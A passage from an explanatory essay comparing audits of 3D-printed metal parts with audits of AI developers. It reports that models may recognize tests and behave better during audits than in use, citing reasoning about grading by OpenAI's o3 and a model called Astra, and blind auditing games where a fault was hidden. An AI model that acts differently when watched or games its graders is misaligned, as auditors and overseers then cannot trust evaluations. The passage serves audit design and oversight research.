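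The experiments provide little evidence about manufacturers that falsify their own records. The researchers who weakened metal parts in 2021 tested inspection methods, not whether a buyer could expose a dishonest supplier. NASA's rules also leave most record-keeping to suppliers. A suspicious buyer can still pick delivered parts at random and have an independent laboratory test them, because the metal's strength doesn't depend on who tests it.

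An auditor who suspects an AI developer has fewer backup checks than an inspector of printed metal parts. The developer may supply a different model from the one it sells, and even the right model may behave differently during the audit. The blind auditing games are more relevant here than the printing experiments because in the games one team deliberately hid a fault from another.

Someone has to plan a change to a metal part that avoids the inspected areas, but a model's ability to recognize tests can also make an audit misleading without anyone planning it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about grading during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, and OpenAI reports a slight increase in such reasoning during Astra's training. A developer could therefore declare its training run accurately and still produce a model that behaves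 better in an audit than in use.
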